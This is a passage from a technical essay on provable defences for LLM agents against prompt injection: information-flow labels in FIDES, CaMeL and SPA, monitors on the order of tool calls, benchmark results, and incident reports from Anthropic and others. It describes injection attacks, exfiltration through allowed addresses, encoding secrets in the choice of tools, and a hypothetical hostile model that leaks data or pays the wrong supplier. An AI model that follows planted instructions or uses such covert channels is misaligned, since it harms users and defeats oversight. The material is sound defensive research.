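For explicit secrecy, the arguments are constants, and anything the tool writes where outsiders can see it depends only on those constants and on items at level L. The stores d₁ and d₂ agree on all of these, so the results agree at level L. The result and everything the tool may have written receive the join of the labels of all the tool's inputs, so the invariant still holds.

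**Finish** leaves the store unchanged and sends the reply to the user. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless. If some data is off limits to the user, the scaffold can run the policy check here too.

A run is a series of such steps. If two steps each preserve low-equivalence, then running one after the other also preserves it. By induction, the properties hold for runs of any length.

The same induction works for integrity. A value labelled T has only trusted data as input, so under the trusted-action rule the model chooses every consequential call based on a conversation that contains only trusted text.

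### Why this covers every model

The model appears only in the Query case of the proof, which uses the model's input, not its output. The scaffold would give the reply the same label whether it was a faithful summary, an encrypted copy of the salary list or gibberish. A filter that searches outgoing messages for salary figures would miss the encrypted copy. The proof uses no property of the model, so the guarantee holds for any model.

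Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model, but their theorem also covers models that sample at random. Let r be the complete list of random draws that a model makes during a run, and let M_r be the model with those draws fixed in advance. M_r is deterministic, so the theorem applies to it. This is true for every r, so the guarantee holds however the draws turn out, and the claim involves no probability. One function can supply all the answers in a run because each query in the loop contains a longer history than the one before, so no query repeats. If a query did repeat, a random model might answer it in two ways, which a function cannot do.

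The integrity result holds even if the model is hostile, but it does not guarantee that the model does what the user wanted. The label T on a reply means that only trusted text went into it, not that the reply is sensible. A hostile model can read an honest request to pay Acme and choose to pay another approved supplier, even though no untrusted text influenced the decision.

The confidentiality guarantee also depends on how a company combines the two rules. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The manager may not read an email that only the user received, so a strict permitted-flow rule would block the summary that the user asked the assistant to send her. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues therefore let tools such as send_email run if either rule holds. Kolluri and colleagues do the same for tools that send data. In a conversation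 free of untrusted text, the agent may therefore send data to people outside the data's reader set, on the reasoning that the user must have intended it. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker cannot trigger the disclosure.

This is a reasonable compromise against attackers, but it gives up the claim about recipients. A hostile model could look up the salary list in a trusted company database and send it to anyone, because trusted action alone would allow the call. An honest model could also send it to the wrong Anna by mistake. Kolluri and colleagues therefore list the planning model among the components they trust. To keep confidentiality independent of the model, the company has to enforce permitted flow without exception and give the manager reading rights to the emails she is supposed to hear about.

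### Hiding text from the planning model

With the basic planner, the office assistant can hardly do its job. If it reads three emails from strangers, its conversation becomes untrusted, and the trusted action policy blocks the message to the manager. The Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, remedies this by dividing the work between a planning model, which chooses the tool calls but does not read untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools.

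The scaffold connects the two with variables. When a tool returns untrusted text, the scaffold stores it under a name and puts only the name into the planning model's conversation. For the summary, the planning model makes three calls:

1. read_emails(number=3), whose result the scaffold stores as #read_emails_0;
2. query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0), which passes the emails to the quarantined model and stores the summary as #query_llm_0;
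3. send_message(to=manager, message=#query_llm_0).

Just before the third call, the scaffold replaces #query_llm_0 with the summary. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a conversation without untrusted text, so they are labelled T. The summary carries the label U and the readers common to all three emails. The company can now let send_message run with untrusted text if the decision and the recipient are trusted, and still check the text against the permitted-flow rule.

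The quarantined model counts as a tool that reads its arguments and changes nothing in the store, so the proof needs no new case for it. The MakeCall step gives the model's output the joined label of its inputs, so an attacker cannot use the model to turn untrusted text into trusted text. An attacker can still make it write a bad summary, for example with an email that asks for an empty one, so the claim that a summary is accurate remains model-dependent.

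FIDES checks each field separately and hides only those that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planning model can see the date and amount of a bank transfer, for example, but the description, which a stranger can write, stays in a variable. This gives the model more information, but it can also lead the model to guess. In one test, the user wanted a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planning model treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The run broke no rule, because everything that influenced the decision was trusted.

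Sometimes the planning model needs a text's contents to choose a tool. FIDES lets the model open the variable that holds the text, but the conversation then takes on the text's label, and the policy may block later tool calls. FIDES can also give the model a short answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, which leaves an attacker less room for instructions.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same pair of models differently. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted data arrives, and a quarantined model interprets that data while the program runs. Neither the data nor the quarantined model can change the program. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES allows this but makes the label more restrictive.

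CaMeL also gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy that checks these tags. For pay_invoice, the policy could require that the account number come from the company's supplier register. Policies of this kind can express some rules that comparing two labels in a simple lattice cannot. But as Girrens and Wang point out, the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete, not on one flow rule for the whole system. The statement "every call satisfied its tool's policy" holds for any model output, but the safety case also needs someone to review each policy.

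Labels also have to outlast the conversation. In Girrens and Wang's example, the user asks the agent on Monday to remember the details of the Acme invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If the agent saved the account number without its label, it could treat an attacker's number as trusted on Tuesday. Their system, SPA, stores each value with its label and restores both when a later task uses the value. Until then, the planning model receives only a description of the stored data, such as its type and purpose.

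### What can still leak through choices

The proof covers data that the agent passes on as arguments, but not implicit flows, where an observer infers information from the agent's choice of action. Suppose the planning model has read a confidential file about a merger, and the scaffold holds two public brochures in variables. The model sends an outsider brochure A if the merger is going ahead and brochure B if it is not. Anyone may read either brochure, so permitted flow allows both calls. If the merger file came from a trusted source, trusted action allows them too. But an outsider who knows what each brochure signals learns whether the merger is going ahead.

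FIDES stops the leak through the Monday or Tuesday invitation described earlier if its policy counts the date as information sent to the guests. The model writes the date after reading the secret, so the date carries the secret's label. By contrast, a brochure stored in a variable keeps its own public label, and only the choice between the two brochures depends on the secret.

Each such choice among 8 tools carries up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so 20 calls carry up to 60 bits, more than the 53 or so needed for a 16-digit card number. To reach this maximum, the policy has to allow all eight tools at every step, and the observer has to see which one ran each time. An outsider who receives only an occasional message learns much less, but choices among variables and recipients can add to the total. Differences in timing and network packet size can also leak information, but Costa and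 colleagues leave them out of their model.

A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out implicit flows. Explicit secrecy applies the same actions g to both stores, d₁ and d₂. Under non-interference, the agent runs once from each store, choosing its own actions each time, and an outsider must still see the same results. The brochure example fails this test because the two runs send different brochures. Costa and colleagues reject non-interference as too restrictive for FIDES. In practice, once the assistant had read one confidential file, it could not use any tool with effects visible to outsiders.

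Girrens and Wang show that an agent can track implicit flows if it plans before it reads. In SPA, the planning model writes the complete plan before any tool runs, so it cannot encode a secret read during the task in its choice of tools. Any choice that depends on data has to appear in the plan as a branch or a loop. Before the plan runs, a checker gives every step inside a branch the label of the data in the branch's condition, as well as the labels of the step's own inputs. The checker would reject a plan that sends brochure A or B depending on the merger file, because both sending steps carry the file's label.

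SPA's checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to the integrity rules, which reject plans that pass untrusted tool results to more sensitive actions. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of tracking implicit flows alone.

For a system like FIDES, "no exfiltration" is too strong a claim. The claim in the safety case should be "no explicit flow to an unauthorised reader", with leaks through choices and timing listed as exclusions. If an attacker could gain much from a few bits, such as whether a merger is going ahead, the company also needs a stricter rule of the kind described earlier, such as a ban on contacting outsiders in any run that has opened the merger file.

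### Rules on the order of tool calls

Other systems check the order of tool calls and ignore where the data came from. A typical rule requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's records. For the office assistant, it could be that pay_invoice runs for invoice i only if an approval of i came earlier:

for every step k that pays invoice i, there is a step j < k that records an approval of i

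A monitor enforces this rule by keeping a list of approved invoices and blocking payment of any invoice not on it. The proof is again by induction over the steps. At the start there are no payments, so none precedes its approval, and no permitted step can change that. As in FIDES, the proof uses only the scaffold's own records and holds for any call the model requests. The approval has to come from a source that the model cannot imitate, such as a button in the accounting software.

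The review by Dantas and colleagues places AgentSpec and Agent-C in this family. Both check each action just before it runs. AgentSpec builds on automata, which represent a rule as a set of states with permitted moves between them. Agent-C builds on temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The claim "no call that breaks the rule at that point will run" holds for any model output, provided that every call passes through the monitor and the monitor bases its decisions on reliable records. The second condition excludes rules that depend on a model's opinion, such as whether a message sounds suspicious.

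VeriGuard (2025) does part of its work before the agent starts. Dantas and colleagues classify it as theorem proving, in which software checks a program against a formal contract that states precisely what the program must guarantee. Such a proof covers every input the contract allows. If the verified code controls the tool calls, its guarantees hold whatever the model requests.

A proof cannot show whether the contract expresses the rule the company meant, which is a particular concern if a language model translated it from plain English. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language describes tasks for planning software, so the figures may not carry over to contracts for tool calls.

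Dantas and colleagues also find that runtime monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, because a monitor cannot check actions the agent has not yet proposed.

Order rules and label rules prevent different failures. An order rule would let the assistant pay an invoice after a genuine approval, even if the account number came from an attacker's email. The label rules would stop that payment but allow an unapproved payment to a trusted payee. Costa and colleagues note that their loop can easily keep a record of past actions and check both kinds of rule before each call. For the office assistant, pay_invoice would then need a recorded approval, a trusted decision and a trusted payee, and the loop would enforce all three conditions for any model output.

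## Choosing how much to leave to the model

A company could run the office assistant with all the label checks and keep untrusted text in variables that the planning model can never open. Costa and colleagues tested this design, the strictest one, on AgentDojo, and no prompt injection succeeded, even with the policy checks switched off. But the agent, using GPT-4o, completed only 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the kind of work. Designers therefore usually relax the rules, and each relaxation makes part of the safety case depend on measured model behaviour instead of proof.

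### Tasks that depend on what the emails say

Many tasks need the agent to read something before anyone can know the right action. To define these tasks, let D be the set of states that the mailbox and other stored data might be in when a task begins. Let Solve(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task from state d, where each sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if

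⋂ over d in D of Solve(d) ≠ ∅

This means that at least one sequence works in every possible state. All other tasks are data-dependent.

Sending the manager a summary of three emails is data-independent because the tool calls are the same whatever the emails say. The summary is passed in a variable. But suppose the user asks the assistant to read the three newest emails, check whether any requests a meeting and, if so, create the calendar event. The assistant has to call set_event if an email proposes meeting Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3 pm, but must not call it if no email requests a meeting. No single sequence of tool calls suits both mailboxes, so a planner whose actions never depend on untrusted text will fail on one of them. Even an ideal model would fail, because it would receive the same conversation in both cases.

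Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, but 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Label rules cannot distinguish this from prompt injection, because in both cases text from an untrusted file determines what the agent does.

### Letting the model see short answers

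For the meeting request, the planning model needs to learn only one fact from the emails. FIDES can provide it in five steps:

1. The assistant calls read_emails, and the scaffold stores the emails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers whether they contain a meeting request. The scaffold restricts its output to yes or no.
3. The planning model opens this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details of the event, which stay in a variable.
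5. The planning model calls set_event with that variable.

The answer is still untrusted, because an attacker's email may have influenced it. FIDES therefore adds a type to the label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry: yes or no, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. A policy can let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential action and still block untrusted free text.

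The scaffold can limit an attacker's influence whichever model is used. Suppose the only information the planning model receives from untrusted text is m yes-or-no answers. If the user's request, the trusted data and the model's random draws are fixed, the model's actions depend only on those answers. Each answer at most doubles the number of possible courses of action, so an attacker who controls all the answers can choose among at most 2^m. Five answers allow at most 2⁵ = 32 courses of action, and twenty allow just over a million. The bound holds even if later questions depend on earlier answers, provided the scaffold caps the number of questions at m. If the planning model can also learn that a query failed, each question has three possible outcomes, and the limit for five questions rises to 3⁵ = 243.

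Some of the 32 courses of action may still be harmful. If the assistant pays a supplier once an email confirms that the goods have arrived, an attacker needs only one false "yes" to trigger a payment for goods that never came. Engineers can run the planning model on all 32 combinations of answers and inspect the resulting actions, but if the model samples at random, they will see only some of the actions it could take. Gates such as the €100 limit still apply to every course of action. The safety case also needs a measurement of how often the quarantined model answers correctly, including on emails written to mislead it.

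The bound does not count data that stays in variables. In the meeting task, an attacker's email can supply the date, title and guests of the event. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let the calendar tool run if either the permitted flow or the trusted action condition held. If a company kept that exception and also treated decisions based on a yes-or-no answer as trusted, an attacker could request a meeting and get the quarantined model to copy the other two emails into the invitation. The call would pass as a trusted action even though the attacker has no right to read those emails. Enforcing permitted flow on every invitation closes this gap. The experiments did not test this combination because their planner left out restricted outputs, which most AgentDojo tasks do not need.

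Longer answers let an attacker convey much more. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests letting a coding agent see untrusted documentation only as a strictly formatted description, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), discussing the paper under the same title, doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could name a function run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance, after a command that deletes files. A 30-character name made of lower-case letters and underscores can carry about 143 bits, compared with 5 bits for five yes-or-no answers. At that length, counting the possibilities no longer helps, and the company has to measure how often the model obeys instructions contained in function names.

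### Changing a label

Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted. The integrity proof still applies, but with the added assumption that every endorsement was justified. Costa and colleagues note that a system could endorse a document after a prompt-injection classifier finds no attack in it, and warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The claim that no attacker's text influences a payment would then hold only as often as the classifier catches the attacks.

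A person can also endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential tool call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve each call separately. Endorsement saves nine interruptions but leaves the user only one opportunity to notice a harmful item. If an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user endorses the email without noticing it, the scaffold will treat that item as a trusted instruction.

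Declassification lowers the confidentiality label on data, for example by adding people to its permitted readers. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of their agent because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. A user may want a supplier to know the delivery date mentioned in an internal email, but not the price the company is willing to pay. Approving one message that contains the date is safer than adding the supplier to the readers of the whole email. A company that allows declassification can still prove that no other data reaches an unauthorised reader, but it has to measure how often people or models choose the wrong data to release.

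### Approvals and exemptions

The scaffold can ask a person to approve a call that fails the policy instead of blocking it. This guarantees that no such call runs without approval, whatever the model outputs. How reliably people approve the right calls has to be measured, and they may stop reading the requests if they receive too many. In Kolluri and colleagues' design, the label check triggers the request, so injected text cannot suppress it. An attacker may still be able to influence what the request displays, so Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the user the data's labels and origin, which the attacker cannot alter.

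Companies also exempt tools that seem unlikely to do harm. In the FIDES experiments, an agent that had read untrusted text could still create a calendar event without guests, or post a Slack message without links if everyone in the channel was allowed to read its contents. One AgentDojo attack succeeded without breaking the policy because its goal was to create such an event. For a web-browsing agent, Kolluri and colleagues exempt scrolling, hovering and opening or closing tabs because they assume attackers cannot manipulate what these actions do.

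The proof doesn't cover exempt tool calls, so the company has to justify assuming that the tool is harmless and, if misuse would be a nuisance, measure how often misuse happens. For example, a calendar event without guests leaks nothing, but a false reminder that a bill is due tomorrow could still lead the user to pay it.

### What the checks cost in FIDES

Tests on the AgentDojo benchmark show how much these choices affect security and usefulness. Costa and colleagues (2025) used 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals from the benchmark's four simulated environments, and paired each task with every attacker goal from the same environment. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions in data the agent would read, telling it to call those tools. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. They averaged their results over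 five runs.

The table shows results for GPT-4o. The percentages are for tasks without an attack, and the injection counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Planner | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
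| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to 21, even without policy checks. The remaining 21 succeeded because the planning model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, no injections succeeded with either planner, as expected from the proof. The figure of 21 was measured with GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack, so a different model or a more persistent attacker could change it.

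The zero counts only policy violations. AgentDojo itself recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. In their review, Costa and colleagues rejected three kinds of recorded success: calls that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of a reply. In an attack of the last kind, an injected instruction makes the agent tell the user to visit a particular place. This breaks no rule about tool calls, but the user receives an attacker's advertisement as the assistant's opinion, so a safety case has to cover such replies separately.

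The basic planner completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments without checks and 42% with them. FIDES with checks completed 50%, and 61% when it used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Travel was an exception for GPT-4o. The checks did not limit the basic planner there because many Travel tasks use tools that are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text.

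Some completed tasks were lucky guesses, including the password change after a large bank transaction, described earlier. If GPT-4o had opened the transaction's description, its conversation would have become untrusted and the policy would have blocked the change. GPT-4o could therefore complete the task without an exception to the policy only by not reading the description. A safety case cannot treat passing every check as evidence that the model had good reasons for its actions.

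The strictest planner also guessed in one banking task, where it identified the price of a New Year's gift by picking the only transaction dated 1 January. Every travel task requires reading untrusted text, so the 43% of travel tasks that this planner completed with GPT-4o must reflect guesses or gaps in the benchmark's scoring. With o1, it completed 2%.

### Counting how often the agent needs a person

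Comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent may be unfair, because few companies would let the unprotected agent act alone. Kolluri and colleagues, writing in February 2026, point out that real agents often ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore measure how much human help an agent needs. Let v be the number of calls in a run that require a person's intervention. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is

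TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ (number of all tasks)

TCR@0 counts the tasks an agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ counts those it completes with unlimited help. Earlier work compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the TCR@∞ of unprotected ones.

The agent Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES but tells the planning model which labels and policies apply. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it plans to make next. It can then either ask the user to endorse the data or open it without endorsement. For example, if the user only wants the model to report a password-reset link, no consequential call will follow, so the model can open the email without asking the user.

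On AgentDojo with GPT-5, the four agents they compared performed as follows:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Without any human help, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. But the improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and had a higher load (23.8 against 7.8). A company that changes its model therefore has to measure autonomy again, although the label guarantees still hold. The load is also hard to compare between agents that complete different numbers of tasks, because it excludes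 interventions in failed tasks.

Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the environment, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with label checks. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

The AgentDojo comparison is weak evidence of how well human approval resists attack, because the researchers only counted the interventions each run would need and assumed that a person would approve the legitimate calls and stop the malicious ones. They did measure how often attacks succeeded on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents that uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The user's tasks in WASP are posting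 a comment and upvoting a post, both data-independent. The result therefore confirms that the design works when an agent can ignore untrusted text, but WASP does not test the harder tasks that require reading it.

### Fixed plans and memory between requests

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, leaves less to the model while the agent is working, because the model cannot revise its plan. If the checker finds a forbidden flow, SPA abandons the request instead of requesting a safer plan. This prevents untrusted results from shaping a new plan, but an avoidable planning mistake also ends the task.

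Girrens and Wang ran SPA with gpt-5.4-nano on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo. Four attacks (0.4%) succeeded without label checks, all in a single banking task, and none succeeded with them. The checks also rejected the plan in about 53% of runs, which explains most of the fall in completed tasks from 53% to 29% reported earlier. On this benchmark, fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the label checks stopped only four more while preventing many tasks from being completed. The checks are still useful in a safety case because they also cover attacks the benchmark does not contain.

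The 29% is not directly comparable with FIDES's 50% because the experiments used different models and SPA applied a stricter rule. Costa and colleagues ignored the integrity of a tool's arguments in their experiments, whereas SPA rejects a call if any argument is less trusted than the tool requires. Girrens and Wang suggest that separate requirements for each argument, or endorsement after an explicit check, could recover some of the lost tasks.

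SPA has a stricter mode that hides the descriptions of the installed tools from the planning model, because a malicious tool developer could put instructions in them. The model invents descriptions of the tools it needs, and other software tries to match them to the installed ones. This matching failed in about three quarters of runs. 14% of tasks succeeded without label checks and 7% with them, so in this form the mode is too unreliable for most uses.

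A fixed plan protects only one request, and an attacker's text can remain in the agent's memory after that request ends. SPA therefore stores labels with its data and shows the planning model only a description of the data. The description gives the data's format and meaning, why it was produced and which request it came from. If the data is relevant to a later request, the model includes a step in its plan to retrieve it.

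To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored the necessary data, later plans retrieved it in 95% of cases without label checks and 90% with them. The rates were 80% and 73% when cases where the data had never been stored were counted as failures. The planning model can therefore usually recognise useful data from a description alone.

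The label checks lowered the completion rate in these conversations from 62.5% to 35.3%. AgentDojo recorded attack success rates of 0.3% without the checks and 0.2% with them. The 0.2% figure amounts to about two runs, and in two of the recorded successes SPA had rejected the plan. When the researchers turned the label checks off and let the planning model read stored values directly, the attack success rate was still only 0.6%. They caution that the attack was a weak test of memory, because few of the planted instructions were designed to take effect in a later request. The experiment gives good evidence that agents can reuse hidden data, but little evidence about how often delayed attacks would succeed without the protection.

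### A choice in production

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, routinely handles data-dependent tasks. According to Microsoft's documentation, it might respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another, depending on the evidence it finds. Some of that evidence comes from logs, where an attacker may be able to plant text.

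Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, presents what two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, learned from a year of running this agent. They keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, arguing that if every meaningful action needed approval, people would still be operating the system themselves. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, because of a poisoned log entry or its own mistake, so they put controls where the agent cannot reach them. The article's opening argument gives no failure rates, so it supports the design more than any particular level of safety.

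Customers choose how much to leave to the model by selecting one of three run modes. In ReadOnly mode, the agent only monitors. In Review mode, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In Autonomous mode, it acts without waiting for approval. Microsoft advises customers to start with Review and switch to Autonomous once they are confident in the pattern. That confidence comes from past incidents, which may have included no attacks, so a good record in Review mode is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a log entry written to deceive it.

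Access rights limit the agent in every mode. Microsoft states that connections to Google Cloud start with read access, and that selecting write access in the agent does not add any rights in Google Cloud. An administrator can temporarily lend the agent permission for an action, but according to Microsoft's instructions, the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights. A customer can therefore claim, for any model output, that the agent cannot exceed the rights it holds or borrows, provided the cloud provider enforces them. Any claim that the agent was right to restart a service depends on measured behaviour in Autonomous mode and on the reviewer's judgement in Review mode.

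The company with the office assistant can make this choice separately for each tool. It could let the assistant freely create events that have no guests, base meeting requests on a single yes-or-no answer, and ask the user before inviting anyone outside the company. For pay_invoice, where a mistake costs money that may be hard to recover, it could always require the trusted payee and the recorded approval, and accept that the assistant will leave some genuine invoices for a person to pay.

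## Checking what the proof takes for granted

Every proof about the office assistant has the form "if A is true, then φ holds for every model". A describes the trusted base, which is everything outside the model that must work as assumed, including the scaffold, the tools, the operating system, and the people who write the rules and approve requests. If A is false, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the assistant the company is running.

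Most model-independent claims about agents rest on the six assumptions below. The first refers to the enforcement point, the place in the scaffold or operating system where fixed rules allow or block an action.

| Assumption | For the office assistant | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the enforcement point | Only the payment gate can reach the bank | Find every process that holds the bank password, and try to pay without going through the gate |
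| Labels are right at the source | A stranger's email never arrives as trusted | List who can write to each data field, send test items from outside accounts and inspect the labels |
| Each tool does only what its description says | send_message writes to the named recipient and nobody else | Read the code, fix the version and compare calls with the mail server's records |
| The policy forbids what it should | No allowed address offers a way to send data to a stranger | List every function at each allowed address, and try each one with an outsider's account |
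| The isolation software has no exploitable flaw | Code in a sandbox cannot reach the rest of the machine | Remove unneeded features, install security fixes, and have people and models try to break out |
| People approve with care | The user reads the payee's name before clicking | Plant requests that deserve refusal, and count the approvals |

Most of these checks can show that an assumption is false but not that it is true. The most detailed public account of how such assumptions fail is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), which covers two years of work on the chat service claude.ai, the programming tool Claude Code and the office product Claude Cowork. The cases are believable, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. But they include only failures that came to light and that Anthropic chose to publish, so they show what can go wrong but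 not how often. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens similarly says that the explanations in later incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are plausible, but that the public cannot tell whether anything is missing.

### Actions that never reach the gate

Claude Code works on a folder of program files on a developer's computer, and before it begins, it asks whether she trusts the folder. The folder can contain a settings file that defines hooks, which are commands that run automatically. Claude Code used to read this file at start-up, before asking, so a stranger's hook could run before the developer had answered. The false premise was that nothing in the folder takes effect until the user grants trust. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws of this general kind. Each time, Anthropic changed the program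 to read the folder's settings only after the user has agreed.

The model played no part in these failures. A proof about tool calls would have been valid but irrelevant, because the harm could happen without one. Engineers checking this assumption should therefore start from the harm and ask which processes could move money or send data.

The search is short if only one process can cause the harm. If the bank password exists only inside the payment gate, every payment must go through the gate, whatever else is running on the machine. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to theft. Nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files and addresses a program can reach) if the credentials never enter it.

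An agent's output can also take effect later, in another program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises companies to stop agents from writing to configuration files, wherever they are located, because the hooks and tools that these files start often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit such a file can therefore affect what runs outside the sandbox without breaking out. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security firm Pillar Security, describes seven case studies of popular coding tools in which the boundary failed when trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with a restricted agent. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. Karliner sells security for agents, but his conclusion agrees with NVIDIA's advice. For the office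 assistant, an accounting program that automatically pays any bill attached to a calendar event would be inside that boundary.

The boundary can also move after engineers have checked it. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved the local tool servers outside, partly because some have to communicate with other programs on the user's computer.

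Anthropic judges that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That judgment is reasonable for claims about the code. But a claim that Cowork can touch only the folder the user selected now needs an exception for the tool servers, which Anthropic treats like any other software a user installs. A safety case written for the original design would therefore have become partly false even though the model had not changed.

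### Labels that are wrong at the source

In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a colleague's routine instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The researchers ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

The false premise here is that the user wants whatever they enter. FIDES also relies on this, because it normally labels the user's request as trusted, so the trusted-action rule would have allowed every call. Only the permitted-flow rule would have blocked the transfer, and only if it was enforced without exception and the credentials file carried a label restricting its readers.

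The result of 24 out of 25 shows that one prompt worked reliably on one model, but not how often employees fall for such a trick. Anthropic argues that better training would not have helped, because its model-level defences are meant to detect departures from the user's intentions, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Its remedy is to keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing request, whoever asked for it.

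Labels can also be wrong when they record how data arrived instead of who wrote it. In Anthropic's example, a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can pass a malware check and still deliver a file in which a stranger has planted instructions. If one agent summarises a web page for another, and the scaffold trusts the summary because it came from the company's own agent, the scaffold ends up trusting the web page's author too. Labels that follow the join rule would prevent this.

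Even internal chat needs a cautious label. After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt that had worked in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that several internal agents read Slack. A rule that treats employees' messages as trusted would have labelled the attack T when those agents read it. The people who can write to a field therefore include anyone whose text an employee might paste into it.

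### Tools that do more than they declare

The proof for FIDES assumes that each tool reads and writes only what its description declares. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) describes a software package that violated this assumption. It posed as a tool for the email service Postmark and secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. If the company had installed it as send_message, the gate would have run the call because the manager was on the list of permitted recipients. The attacker would have received the summary even though every step of the proof held.

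Comparing the tool's calls with the mail server's records would expose the extra recipient, unless the tool adds it only outside tests. It is safer to have the mail server also reject recipients who are not on the list.

Tools that run on someone else's computers are harder to check. Anthropic points out that engineers can read a local tool's code and lock its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the company approves it. The assumption is then about how the operator will behave in the future, which no inspection today can confirm. Anthropic suggests first running unreviewed remote tools on fake data, in an environment where a malicious one could do little damage.

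A description can also be wrong without malice. Willison (2026) discusses a flaw that the security firm PromptArmor found in an agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent ran commands beginning with "cat", which normally displays a file, without asking for approval. But such a command can contain a second one that downloads and runs a program, so the first word doesn't determine what the whole command does. Willison therefore distrusts lists of safe commands. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything the process running it is allowed to do, and to limit the process. The operating system can enforce those limits without interpreting the command's text.

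### What an allowed destination grants

Claude Cowork can contact only addresses on a list. The list has to include the address of Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. Outside researchers showed that an attacker could use this address to get data out. In their demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox worked as its designers intended, and its network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

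The false premise was that data sent to an approved address stays with an approved party. Anthropic had treated the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because approving an address permits every function that anyone can use there.

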